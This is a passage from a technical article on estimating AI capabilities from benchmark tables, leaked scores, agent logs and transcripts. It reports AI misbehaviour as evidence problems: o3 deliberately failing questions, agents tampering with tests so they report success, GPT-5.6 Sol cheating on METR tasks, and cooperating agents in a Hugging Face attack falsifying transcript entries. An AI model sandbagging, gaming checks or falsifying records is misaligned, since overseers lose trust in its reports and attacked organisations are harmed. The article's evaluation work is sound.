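Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, treats right and wrong answers as evidence of a hidden ability. The chance that a model with ability θ gets a question right follows the same curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)])

where *b* is now the difficulty of a single question and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. Researchers first estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of reference models, which have already taken the test.

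Suppose an unknown model answers three questions with *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. It gets the first two right and the third wrong. The best estimate of θ is the value that makes this result most likely. When every *a* is 1, that is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number:

*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>3</sub> = 2

At θ = 1.8, the three chances are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2. The standard error is

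SE = 1 / √(Σ *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)) = 1 / √(0.12 + 0.21 + 0.25) ≈ 1.3

The model's predicted chance of answering a question of difficulty 3 correctly is therefore about 23%, but it would be 8% if θ were one standard error lower and 53% if θ were one standard error higher. A 95% interval would run from 2% to 80%, so three answers are almost no help in predicting the result on a harder question.

Questions are most informative when their difficulty matches the model's ability, because *P*(1 − *P*) is then at its maximum of 1/4. Even with perfectly matched questions, reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take 45 questions with *a* = 1, or 12 with *a* = 2.

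If the model had got all three questions right, there would be no best estimate, because a higher θ would always fit better. Estimators can avoid this by starting from a prior, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But with so few answers, the choice of prior matters as much as the answers do. In the example, this prior would lower the estimate of θ from 1.8 to 0.7, and the predicted chance of getting the hard question right from 23% to 9%.

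*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Maia Polo and colleagues, was an early attempt to use this theory to test models with fewer questions. As Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao describe it in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the method estimates θ from a small set of questions, calculates the model's chance of answering each remaining question correctly, and combines those predictions with a weighted average of its actual results. Bowyer and colleagues got smaller errors with an ordinary regression. They picked questions whose results tracked the full score without duplicating one another, then predicted the full score from the answers to those questions, individually and in pairs. Their main comparison used 5% of the questions and 30 reference models.

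All these methods assume that the new model resembles the reference models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how much predictions can worsen when it doesn't, using a method in which AI judges compare pairs of answers. For models from early 2026, the method's error on science questions was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with ones from early 2025 and 10.39 with ones from 2023. Predictions also got worse when the reference models were newer than the model under test.

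### Filling in a table of benchmarks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between interpolation, which predicts a model's answers to new questions on tests it has taken, and extrapolation, which predicts its results on tests it hasn't taken. Someone with a few leaked scores usually needs to extrapolate. One way is to put published scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for patterns that predict the empty cells.

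Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did this with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells had a score. Their method, BenchPress, first converts each percentage *s* to ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

*x<sub>mb</sub>* = μ + α<sub>*m*</sub> + β<sub>*b*</sub> + *u*<sub>*m*1</sub>*v*<sub>*b*1</sub> + *u*<sub>*m*2</sub>*v*<sub>*b*2</sub>

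Here μ is the overall average, α<sub>*m*</sub> is how far the model is above or below it, and β<sub>*b*</sub> is the same for the benchmark. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of test than others. BenchPress finds the *u* and *v* values that best fit the known scores, with a penalty on large values.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the table has effectively two dimensions. The first is general capability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two dimensions, which is good evidence for using two. They also found that two dimensions explained over 90% of the variation in smaller tables with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence because the smaller table with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, which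 can differ in at most five independent ways.

When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Always predicting each benchmark's average score gave an error of about 10 points. Some errors were much larger, so the 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide. For a predicted score of 60%, the interval would typically run from about 46% to 74%. An August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a similar median error of 4.4 points.

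A harder test used 27 models, predicting each one's scores only from models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores known, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because they count every known score as a perfect prediction. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. With ten of them known, almost half of its errors were counted as zero, so its reported median of 0.5 points was roughly the smallest of the 11 real errors. This problem is smallest for the three models with the most scores, whose errors with ten known were between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

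BenchPress also flags predictions that are likely to be wrong. It checks how much several prediction methods disagree, how many scores the model and the benchmark have, and how closely those scores track the scores of the most similar model and benchmark. A small neural network combines these measures into a risk score. The 20% of predictions with the lowest risk had a median error of 1.8 points.

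The method can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any other model in the table. Errors rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores were most closely correlated with the target's. Removing other models from the target's developer made no clear difference. Knowing the developer is very useful when an estimator has only a model's size and date, but it may add little once several scores are available.

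A language model can make similar predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it didn't. It may have remembered some published scores, which wouldn't help with an unidentified model.

### Fewer scores and unmatched questions

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, a neural network called MatrixFormer. It learned to fill gaps in tables by training on over a million artificial ones, and it needs no further training for a new table. On a table of 118 models and 114 tests, its error was 0.76 standard deviations with up to five of a new model's scores and 0.61 with up to 15. A simple regression had errors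 of 0.79 and 0.72. On an older version of the BenchPress table, MatrixFormer's error was still 0.91 with up to 15 scores. On two tables with few or no gaps, the regression did about as well or slightly better.

Predictions can be far off when a test has very few reference scores. In one batch, a test had only two, and a new model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. The regression's error for that batch rose to 1.41, while MatrixFormer's was 0.72.

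BenchPress and MatrixFormer use only overall scores. If the estimator has the model's answers, the method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) can use information in them that overall scores leave out. It converts questions and answers into vectors and places models close together if they give similar answers to similar questions. To predict a model's score on a test, it averages the scores of the five nearest models that have taken that test. The models needn't have answered any of the same questions, so the method suits answers found in transcripts.

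Helm and colleagues tested this on two public collections of results, HELM and Every Eval Ever, leaving out all other models from the target's developer. With one answer per test on HELM, the average error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 when the share of right answers was used as the estimate. With eight answers per test, the share of right answers was slightly more accurate, with an error of 9.2 points against 10.9. Combining the two estimates reduced the error to 7.3 points.

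Item response theory did very badly on HELM. Its error was about 34 points even with eight answers per test. Each model had answered its own random selection of questions, and without enough shared questions, the method can't determine whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a weak model.

| Method | What the estimator has | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 1, 5 or 10 scores | Median of 9.2, 4.8 or 2.6 points, counting known scores as errors of zero |
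| MatrixFormer | Up to 5 or 15 scores | 0.76 or 0.61 standard deviations on the 118-model table |
| Helm and colleagues, combined with the face-value score | 1 or 8 answers per test | Mean of 12.6 or 7.3 points on HELM, 6.8 or 5.0 on Every Eval Ever |
| Helm and colleagues, combined with table completion | Answers to other tests only | Mean of 10.0 points on HELM, 6.9 on Every Eval Ever |

The errors in the table aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models, benchmarks and error measures. MatrixFormer's are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, while BenchPress's are medians, which aren't affected by how large the worst misses are. When Helm and colleagues applied BenchPress's approach to their own data, its errors in predicting scores on tests a model hadn't taken were 10.5 points on HELM and 9.6 on Every Eval Ever. Their own method was clearly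 better only on Every Eval Ever, or when there were few reference models.

### Found and leaked results

Most of these experiments hid scores or answers at random, but Helm and colleagues point out that real gaps aren't random, because the choice of tests depends partly on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do. Leaked results may be even less representative.

In the invented case, suppose the investigators also find a text file on the rented server listing the model's scores on five benchmarks. BenchPress could use them to predict the other 128. But the scores would be misleading if the operators had run 20 benchmarks and listed only the five most flattering results. A median error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points if the errors are roughly normal. The five most flattering of 20 results would then be about 8 points higher,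 on average, than expected from the model's general ability. BenchPress would count much of this excess as general ability and raise its other predictions too.

Selection can distort examples even more than scores. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance that five random attempts all succeed is 1 in 100,000. But someone who makes 50 attempts has a 57% chance of getting at least five successes. Five genuine transcripts of success establish that the model can sometimes do the task, but the estimator can't tell how often it succeeds without knowing how many attempts there were.

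Unknown settings add further error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 points between harnesses. A change in reasoning budget can have a larger effect. These differences matter most near the top of the scale, because BenchPress's conversion makes the gap between 90% and 95% almost four times as large as the gap between 50% and 55%. An estimator should be wary of inferring much from a very high score if the settings are unknown.

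A model may also have seen the test questions during training. If it has memorised a share *c* of the answers and gets a share *p* of the other questions right, its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A score of 80% would mean a real success rate of 71% if the model had memorised 30% of the answers, and 60% if it had memorised half. Outsiders rarely know *c*, but the pattern of answers may give a clue. In the three-question example, a model that missed the easiest question and got the two harder ones right would have the same estimated ability of 1.8. That pattern is about a seventh as likely as the original, so a long test with many such reversals would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

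An unexpectedly high score on one benchmark is another possible sign, but it could also come from special training that gave the model a real skill. Even if all 40 scores are genuine, about four should fall outside their 90% prediction intervals.

### Abilities outside the common pattern

General scores are least useful for abilities that don't rise and fall with the others. The typical benchmark in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table had a correlation of 0.97 with the benchmark most similar to it. If the correlation is *r*, knowing one score reduces the standard deviation of the other to √(1 − *r*²) of its original value, or 24% when *r* is 0.97. The least predictable benchmark, a set of safety tests, had a best correlation of only 0.62, which would leave 78% of the standard deviation. Some of the high correlations are also unreliable. A test of professional work and a test of web search had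 a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both.

Dangerous abilities may be especially hard to predict. A developer or operator can train a model specifically on hacking or biology, as OpenAI did with copies of gpt-oss-120b, without changing its scores on general tests much. Predictions from the table will miss the effect of such training unless one of the known scores measures the same skill. Predictions from training compute have the same weakness, because they too are based on how models usually develop. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also left out benchmarks with fewer than eight published scores, so a dangerous-capability test that few developers report wouldn't be in the table.

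The five scores in the invented case might show that the agent's model is about as capable overall as a well-known public model, but they would be weak evidence that it is no better at breaking into servers. To judge that, the investigators would want to test its hacking directly, or at least see someone else's test results.

### When every attempt fails

A short test of a dangerous ability often ends without a single success. If the model's real chance of success is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

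(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The bound is therefore

*p* ≤ 3/*n*

After 100 failures, the chance of success is at most about 3% per attempt. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if the bound is low. If the true chance of success per attempt were exactly at the bound, an attacker who made another *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts had no more than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need to see about 28,000 attempts all fail.

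The bound doesn't apply if the attempts tend to fail together. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks, and every attempt fails. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeated attempts add almost no information. The evaluator effectively has ten results, and the model might still be able to do up to 26% of such tasks. A broken tool or badly worded prompt could also make all 100 attempts fail for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

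The bound also applies only to the tasks and conditions tested, so the model might still succeed on easier targets, with a better scaffold or after further training. The bound is meaningless if the model was failing on purpose. If the failures come from a found record, whoever makes the estimate also has to know that nobody removed the successes.

In the invented case, the agent tried the payroll database once and gave up. For a single failure, the approximation gives an impossible upper bound of 300%, and the exact bound is 95%. So even if the log were complete, that failure would rule out only success rates above 95%.

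## Inferring ability from logs and transcripts

A long log can support several conclusions about an AI system's ability, though a single failed attempt supports almost none. The log records an agent working on real tasks with its own scaffold and computing budget, conditions that a later test may not reproduce. To judge ability from it, an investigator has to check which successes are real, work out how much the model did by itself, estimate how hard the tasks were and count the attempts.

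### What a log contains

A typical log contains the instructions and messages the model received, its replies and tool calls, the results of those calls, and details such as times, token counts and error codes. Depending on the model and software, it may also include the model's reasoning, its file and network activity, or a score (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

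Logs and transcripts usually lack some of the information an estimator needs. The operator may have deleted failed runs, or helped the agent in ways that the software didn't record. The log may name the model without giving its exact version or showing whether the operator had trained it further. It may also omit some of the agent's instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these instructions may come partly from the task, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct everything the agent saw.

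A test result can be misread when the log omits the model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose, because scoring too high would bring a penalty. A log without that reasoning would have shown only wrong answers.

### Checking successes and failures

An agent's claim to have finished a task is weak evidence that it did. A record the agent didn't control, such as the web server's own log in the hypothetical break-in case, is much stronger evidence.

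The investigator also has to check how the agent got its result. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, copied a bug fix from a later version of the same code, or changed the test program so that it always reported success. Sometimes the fault is in the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with TAU-bench had some of the benchmark's questions among the examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this from the logs after evaluating the agent.

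Failures need the same scrutiny. In some of the tests that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also examined logs from TAU-bench's airline tasks, using a measure that counts a task only if the agent completes it in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this measure understate the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

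Dubois and colleagues give an example in which models did unexpectedly badly on 40 hacking challenges. Reading some low-scoring transcripts showed that the models had often refused a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. If there are too many transcripts to read, Dubois and colleagues suggest concentrating on suspicious ones, such as successes after very few steps, or runs by a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

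### Separating the model's work from a person's

An investigator can find out who did the work by matching each action to the model output that caused it. A command with no matching output came from a person or another program. If a person's message contained the decisive idea, the success is partly theirs even if the model wrote every command.

It isn't always clear which messages in a transcript came from a person. METR had this problem in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a study of its own staff's Claude Code sessions. When one copy of the program starts another, the instructions it writes can look just like a person's. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but an investigator who doesn't know the users would find this harder to check.

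Human guidance can greatly increase what a system seems able to do. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) compared three estimates of the task length at which its models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeed half the time. METR's benchmark, on which the model works alone, gave two hours. Logs from Anthropic's API, which mostly serves business software, gave 3.5 hours. Conversations in the Claude chat application gave about 19 hours, although Anthropic extrapolated that figure from a fitted line.

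People in a conversation can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes as they go, which probably explains part of the gap. They also choose tasks they expect Claude to manage, and Claude judged its own success. The 19-hour figure therefore applies to people and Claude working together on tasks the people selected. Someone who used it for an unsupervised agent could overestimate the agent's time horizon almost tenfold.

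The success rate might not rise with a better model because, as Anthropic notes, users may bring it harder tasks.

### Estimating how long a person would need

Human working time gives a common scale for the difficulty of very different tasks. Ideally, investigators would time a skilled person doing each task, but they can rarely arrange this for hundreds of transcripts. Several organisations have instead used language models to estimate the times.

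Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had actually spent. The estimates averaged 1.4 hours per task without AI and implied that using Claude had saved about 80% of that time.

Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the duration of 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions. The rank correlation between its estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, the Pearson correlations were 0.46 and 0.67, so Claude's estimates explained about 21% of the variation and the developers' about 45%. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so an investigator who relied on its estimates would tend to underrate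 an agent's most impressive work.

The check was also indirect, because it used short task descriptions rather than whole conversations. The conversations didn't include work that users did elsewhere, such as checking Claude's answers, so Anthropic thinks the estimated time savings are probably somewhat too high.

METR's study used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. Controlled trials were becoming less reliable, because, as METR (2026) explained in an update that February, more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. In the transcript study, GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR then calculated

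time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

It measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. If someone was active in 12 such periods (two hours) and produced work that would have taken eight hours without AI, the factor would be 4. The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

METR checked its model's time estimates against 34 human estimates, and they were usually within a factor of two to three. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.46, because METR's model saw what the agent had produced, and its estimates were compared with human guesses rather than measured times.

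Most of the model's estimates were higher than the human ones. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it processed each session separately, so it missed cases where a later session undid earlier work. METR therefore treats the factors as a soft upper limit on how much AI increased its staff's productivity. For estimating ability, the most useful number is the human time for work that somebody has confirmed, since the savings factor also depends on how efficiently the user worked.

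Consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate. When Anthropic reworded its question, Claude's new duration estimates had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.93 with the old ones, about twice their correlation with the real durations. Epoch AI applied a method like METR's to code changes rather than transcripts. Having the model think harder changed the median estimate by only about 10%, but Epoch AI cautions that METR's validation doesn't apply to these estimates.

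Suppose a language model estimates that a skilled tester would need three hours to break into the web server in the invented case. If the estimate could be off by up to a factor of three either way, the range would be one to nine hours. The investigators could narrow that range by asking a few experienced testers.

### Counting the attempts

If a complete log contains 40 similar attempts and 12 verified successes, the success rate is 12/40, or 30%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent attempts, an approximate 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

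[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With these numbers it is (0.348 ± 0.150)/1.096, or about 18% to 45%. Repeated tries at the same task would make the real uncertainty larger, as they do with a run of failures.

Suppose that the agent made 400 attempts and the operator kept only the 12 successful ones in the log. The success rate is 3%, with an interval of about 2% to 5%, but a reader who thought the log was complete would calculate a rate of 100%.

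A partly complete log can be just as misleading. If the operator kept a share *k*<sub>S</sub> of the successes and a share *k*<sub>F</sub> of the failures, then

true odds of success = recorded odds × *k*<sub>F</sub>/*k*<sub>S</sub>

If a log contains every success but only a tenth of the failures, the success rate calculated from it will be too high. With 12 successes and 28 failures in the log, the calculated rate is 30%, but there were 280 failures in total, so the actual rate is about 4%.

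Other records may show how many attempts are missing. Suppose the successful runs averaged two million tokens each, and a bill shows that the operator paid for 800 million. That would cover about 400 attempts, if failed runs were about as long as successful ones. Without such a record, the investigator can say that the system can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues similarly note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish whether an agent ever does something harmful.

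In the invented case, the agent's chance of getting into the web server on each of its 31 attempts was probably between 0.1% and 12%, assuming that the chance stayed the same and that the agent stopped once it got in. But the agent may have learned from its failures. If its last attempt used a new approach based on what it had learned from the earlier ones, it might get into the next server of that kind on its first try. Luck is a more likely explanation if the last attempt only repeated what had failed before.

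The recovered log covers only six hours of an operation that seems to have lasted three days. If the agent worked at a steady pace, the log would contain about one in twelve of its attempts. The investigators can describe what the agent achieved in those six hours but can't calculate a success rate for the whole operation.

### What counts as a success

The rule for counting successes can change an estimate even if the log is complete. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the rules of the task, for example by extracting hidden code that describes the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

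| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ so much because a time horizon comes from a curve of success against task length. A common form has the same shape as the curve in item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty:

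*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[β(log<sub>2</sub> *t* − log<sub>2</sub> *H*)])

where *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the time horizon and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks. If it completes 50% of eight-hour tasks, *H* is eight hours. If it completes 60% of them, *H* is 19 hours, and if it completes 70%, *H* is about 210 hours. The flatter the curve, the further it has to extend before it reaches 50%.

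A few long tasks can have a large influence on the ability estimate. METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five would take 16 hours or more. Changing the result on three of the 31 long tasks would change the success rate on those tasks by about ten percentage points.

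A run in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or excluded, and none of these rules is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it overstates ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Excluding such runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

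METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. If METR counts a run as a failed software task because the model cheated, someone estimating the model's ability to hack could still count it as a success, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes some of the same skill.

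### Records of the Hugging Face incident

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had much better records than the company did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way helps show what happened but not how common it was. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments, so even the larger set left out most of them.

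To measure how complete the transcripts were, METR took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. With a sample of 100, the uncertainty is about six points either way. The investigators in the invented case could similarly compare the agent's log with the web server's records. If the server recorded 200 requests from the agent and the agent's log contained only 50 of them, three quarters of the requests would be missing from the log.

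| Question | METR's answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models may account for a small share |
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| When did each action happen? | Approximate times, checked against 20 exact ones | The transcripts had only start and end times |
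| Did agents falsify entries as they worked? | Yes, in over 7% of transcripts, as small and obvious tests | Skilful falsification might leave no trace |
| Did agents alter stored transcripts later? | METR found no successful case | METR could not rule it out |

In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that more than 96 transcripts had falsified entries. METR doubts that the agents managed any larger deception, because it would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate skill as well. This argument is reasonable but weaker than checking the transcripts against a copy the agents couldn't reach.

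The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also worried that the agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers had been, which would inflate an estimate of ability. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

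Even with perfect records of this incident, it would be hard to estimate how often a single agent would succeed. The agents shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR concluded that together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. The attack is therefore evidence of what hundreds of cooperating copies can do with a large computing budget.

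The agents' scores on their assigned tasks would also be hard to interpret. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If the true share were 35%, an agent that honestly solved 39% of all the tasks would have solved 60% of the possible ones.

Investigators can't answer some questions from records. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an incident investigation should ask whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances. To find out, investigators would have to run the model again under those circumstances, which they couldn't do here.

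## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

An estimator may have several figures for the same quantity, such as one estimate of a model's size from its memory of obscure facts and another from its memory of famous texts. The estimator must then combine them, judge how wrong the result could be, and report it to someone who has to act on it. Mistakes at this stage usually make the evidence look stronger than it is.

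### Pooling two estimates

Suppose one method gives an estimate of 1 trillion parameters for a model, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, and another gives 500 billion, with a 90% interval of a factor of 2 either way. Because the errors are multiples rather than fixed amounts, the estimator should average the logarithms of the estimates. With parameters counted in billions, the logarithms are *x*<sub>1</sub> = log<sub>10</sub> 1,000 = 3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = log<sub>10</sub> 500 ≈ 2.70. The intervals extend *h*<sub>1</sub> = log<sub>10</sub> 3 ≈ 0.48 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.30 on either side.

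The standard method weights each estimate by its precision, 1/*h*²:

*x* = (*x*<sub>1</sub>/*h*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>/*h*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1/*h*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*h*<sub>2</sub>²)

The first estimate gets 28% of the weight and the second 72%, so *x* is about 2.78, or 610 billion parameters. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on the log scale, the new interval extends

*h* = 1 / √(1/*h*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*h*<sub>2</sub>²) ≈ 0.255

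on either side. That is a factor of 1.8, giving a range from about 340 billion to 1.1 trillion.

Before pooling, the estimator should check that the two estimates are consistent with each other. If both methods are sound, the estimates should differ by less than √(*h*<sub>1</sub>² + *h*<sub>2</sub>²) ≈ 0.56, a factor of 3.7, nine times out of ten, so a factor of two is unremarkable. But if the second estimate had been 50 billion, the formula would give 117 billion, with a range of 65 to 210 billion that contains neither original estimate. The range would be just as narrow as before, because *h* doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are.

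A gap that large usually means the methods measure different things. One might measure total parameters and the other active parameters, which differ by a factor of 23 in gpt-oss-120b. The estimator should then report both figures instead of their average.

### Shared errors and one-sided bounds

The pooled interval is too narrow if the two methods tend to be wrong in the same direction. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the interval extends

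*h* = √(*w*<sub>1</sub>²*h*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>²*h*<sub>2</sub>² + 2ρ*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub>)

on either side. At ρ = 0.5, the factor rises from 1.8 to just over 2, and the range becomes 300 billion to 1.2 trillion. The second method alone was already accurate to within a factor of 2, so the first has added nothing. Choosing better weights for correlated errors would improve the result only to a factor of 1.98.

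Adding more methods doesn't remove the errors they share. Ten independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3, would together be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. If the errors in every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate would be accurate only to within a factor of 2.3, and more estimates could not reduce that below about 2.2.

The tests of obscure facts and famous texts probably share errors, because both measure what a model remembers and rely on open models for comparison. Heavy training on code, for example, could lower both estimates. An estimator can measure some of this correlation by running both methods on the same models of known size. This wouldn't reveal errors that affect only closed models, so it is safer to report an interval at least as wide as the best single method's.

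Shared errors are less of a problem when comparing two models. If the same test overestimates both sizes by 50%, the ratio between them is still correct.

A one-sided bound needs different treatment from an ordinary estimate. Suppose the 500 billion figure came from a knowledge test on a model that often refuses to answer. The model is probably at least that large, but the result is no evidence against a much larger size. The estimator can start from the first method's distribution and weight each possible size by the chance that it exceeds the bound, allowing for error in the bound. This gives a range from about 500 billion to 3.2 trillion, with a median of 1.2 trillion. Ordinary pooling put the top of the range at 1.1 trillion, below the new median.

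Published intervals can lead to the same mistake. Li's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.8, which often refuses, is 74 to 753 billion parameters. Anyone who pooled it with another estimate would be treating 753 billion as a real limit.

### How a method earns trust

An interval's coverage is the share of new cases that fall inside it. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage, and an evaluator can check this by hiding known results, predicting them and counting how many fall inside. The check needs many cases, because if a method's 90% intervals really cover only 75% of cases, at least 18 of 20 test cases will still fall inside them about one time in eleven. The intervals also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since an interval from 0 to 100 covers every possible percentage score.

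BenchPress, the method for filling in missing benchmark scores, sets the width of its intervals from past errors. For each earlier prediction, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divide the error by a risk score *r*, which estimates how unreliable that prediction was. They find the value *q* that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. The interval for a new prediction *ŝ* is then

*ŝ* ± *qr*

This technique, conformal prediction, doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution. BenchPress's 80% intervals were 19.6 points wide on average. With normal errors, its 95% intervals would have been about 30 points wide, but they were 35.4 because large errors were more common than a normal distribution would predict.

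Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked coverage on 23 benchmarks with many known scores. They hid ten scores on each and varied how many of the rest BenchPress could use. The 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores, and their median width fell from 32.3 points with five known scores to 23.0 with 20. The close match is less impressive than it looks because the widths came from errors on the other benchmarks in the same table, which nearly guarantees the right coverage on average.

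A method can also have good average coverage but poor coverage of unusual models. If 15% of models are unusual, a method that covers 95% of ordinary models and only 62% of unusual ones still has 90% coverage overall. A model found on a rented server may well be unusual, especially if someone has trained it for hacking.

Predictions get worse as the reference models age, so testing a method on models a month newer than its references doesn't justify the same confidence in its predictions for models a year newer.

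An estimator may be able to state with reasonable confidence that one model is better than another even if the interval for each score is wide. BenchPress ranked pairs of models correctly on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

A method can also pass a held-out test without using the evidence, by guessing what is usually true. If its accuracy doesn't fall when evaluators shuffle the weights or hide the models' names, it is guessing in this way.

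Intervals are hardest to trust beyond the largest reference model. For a straight line fitted to *n* models, the usual formula widens the interval at size *x* by a factor of

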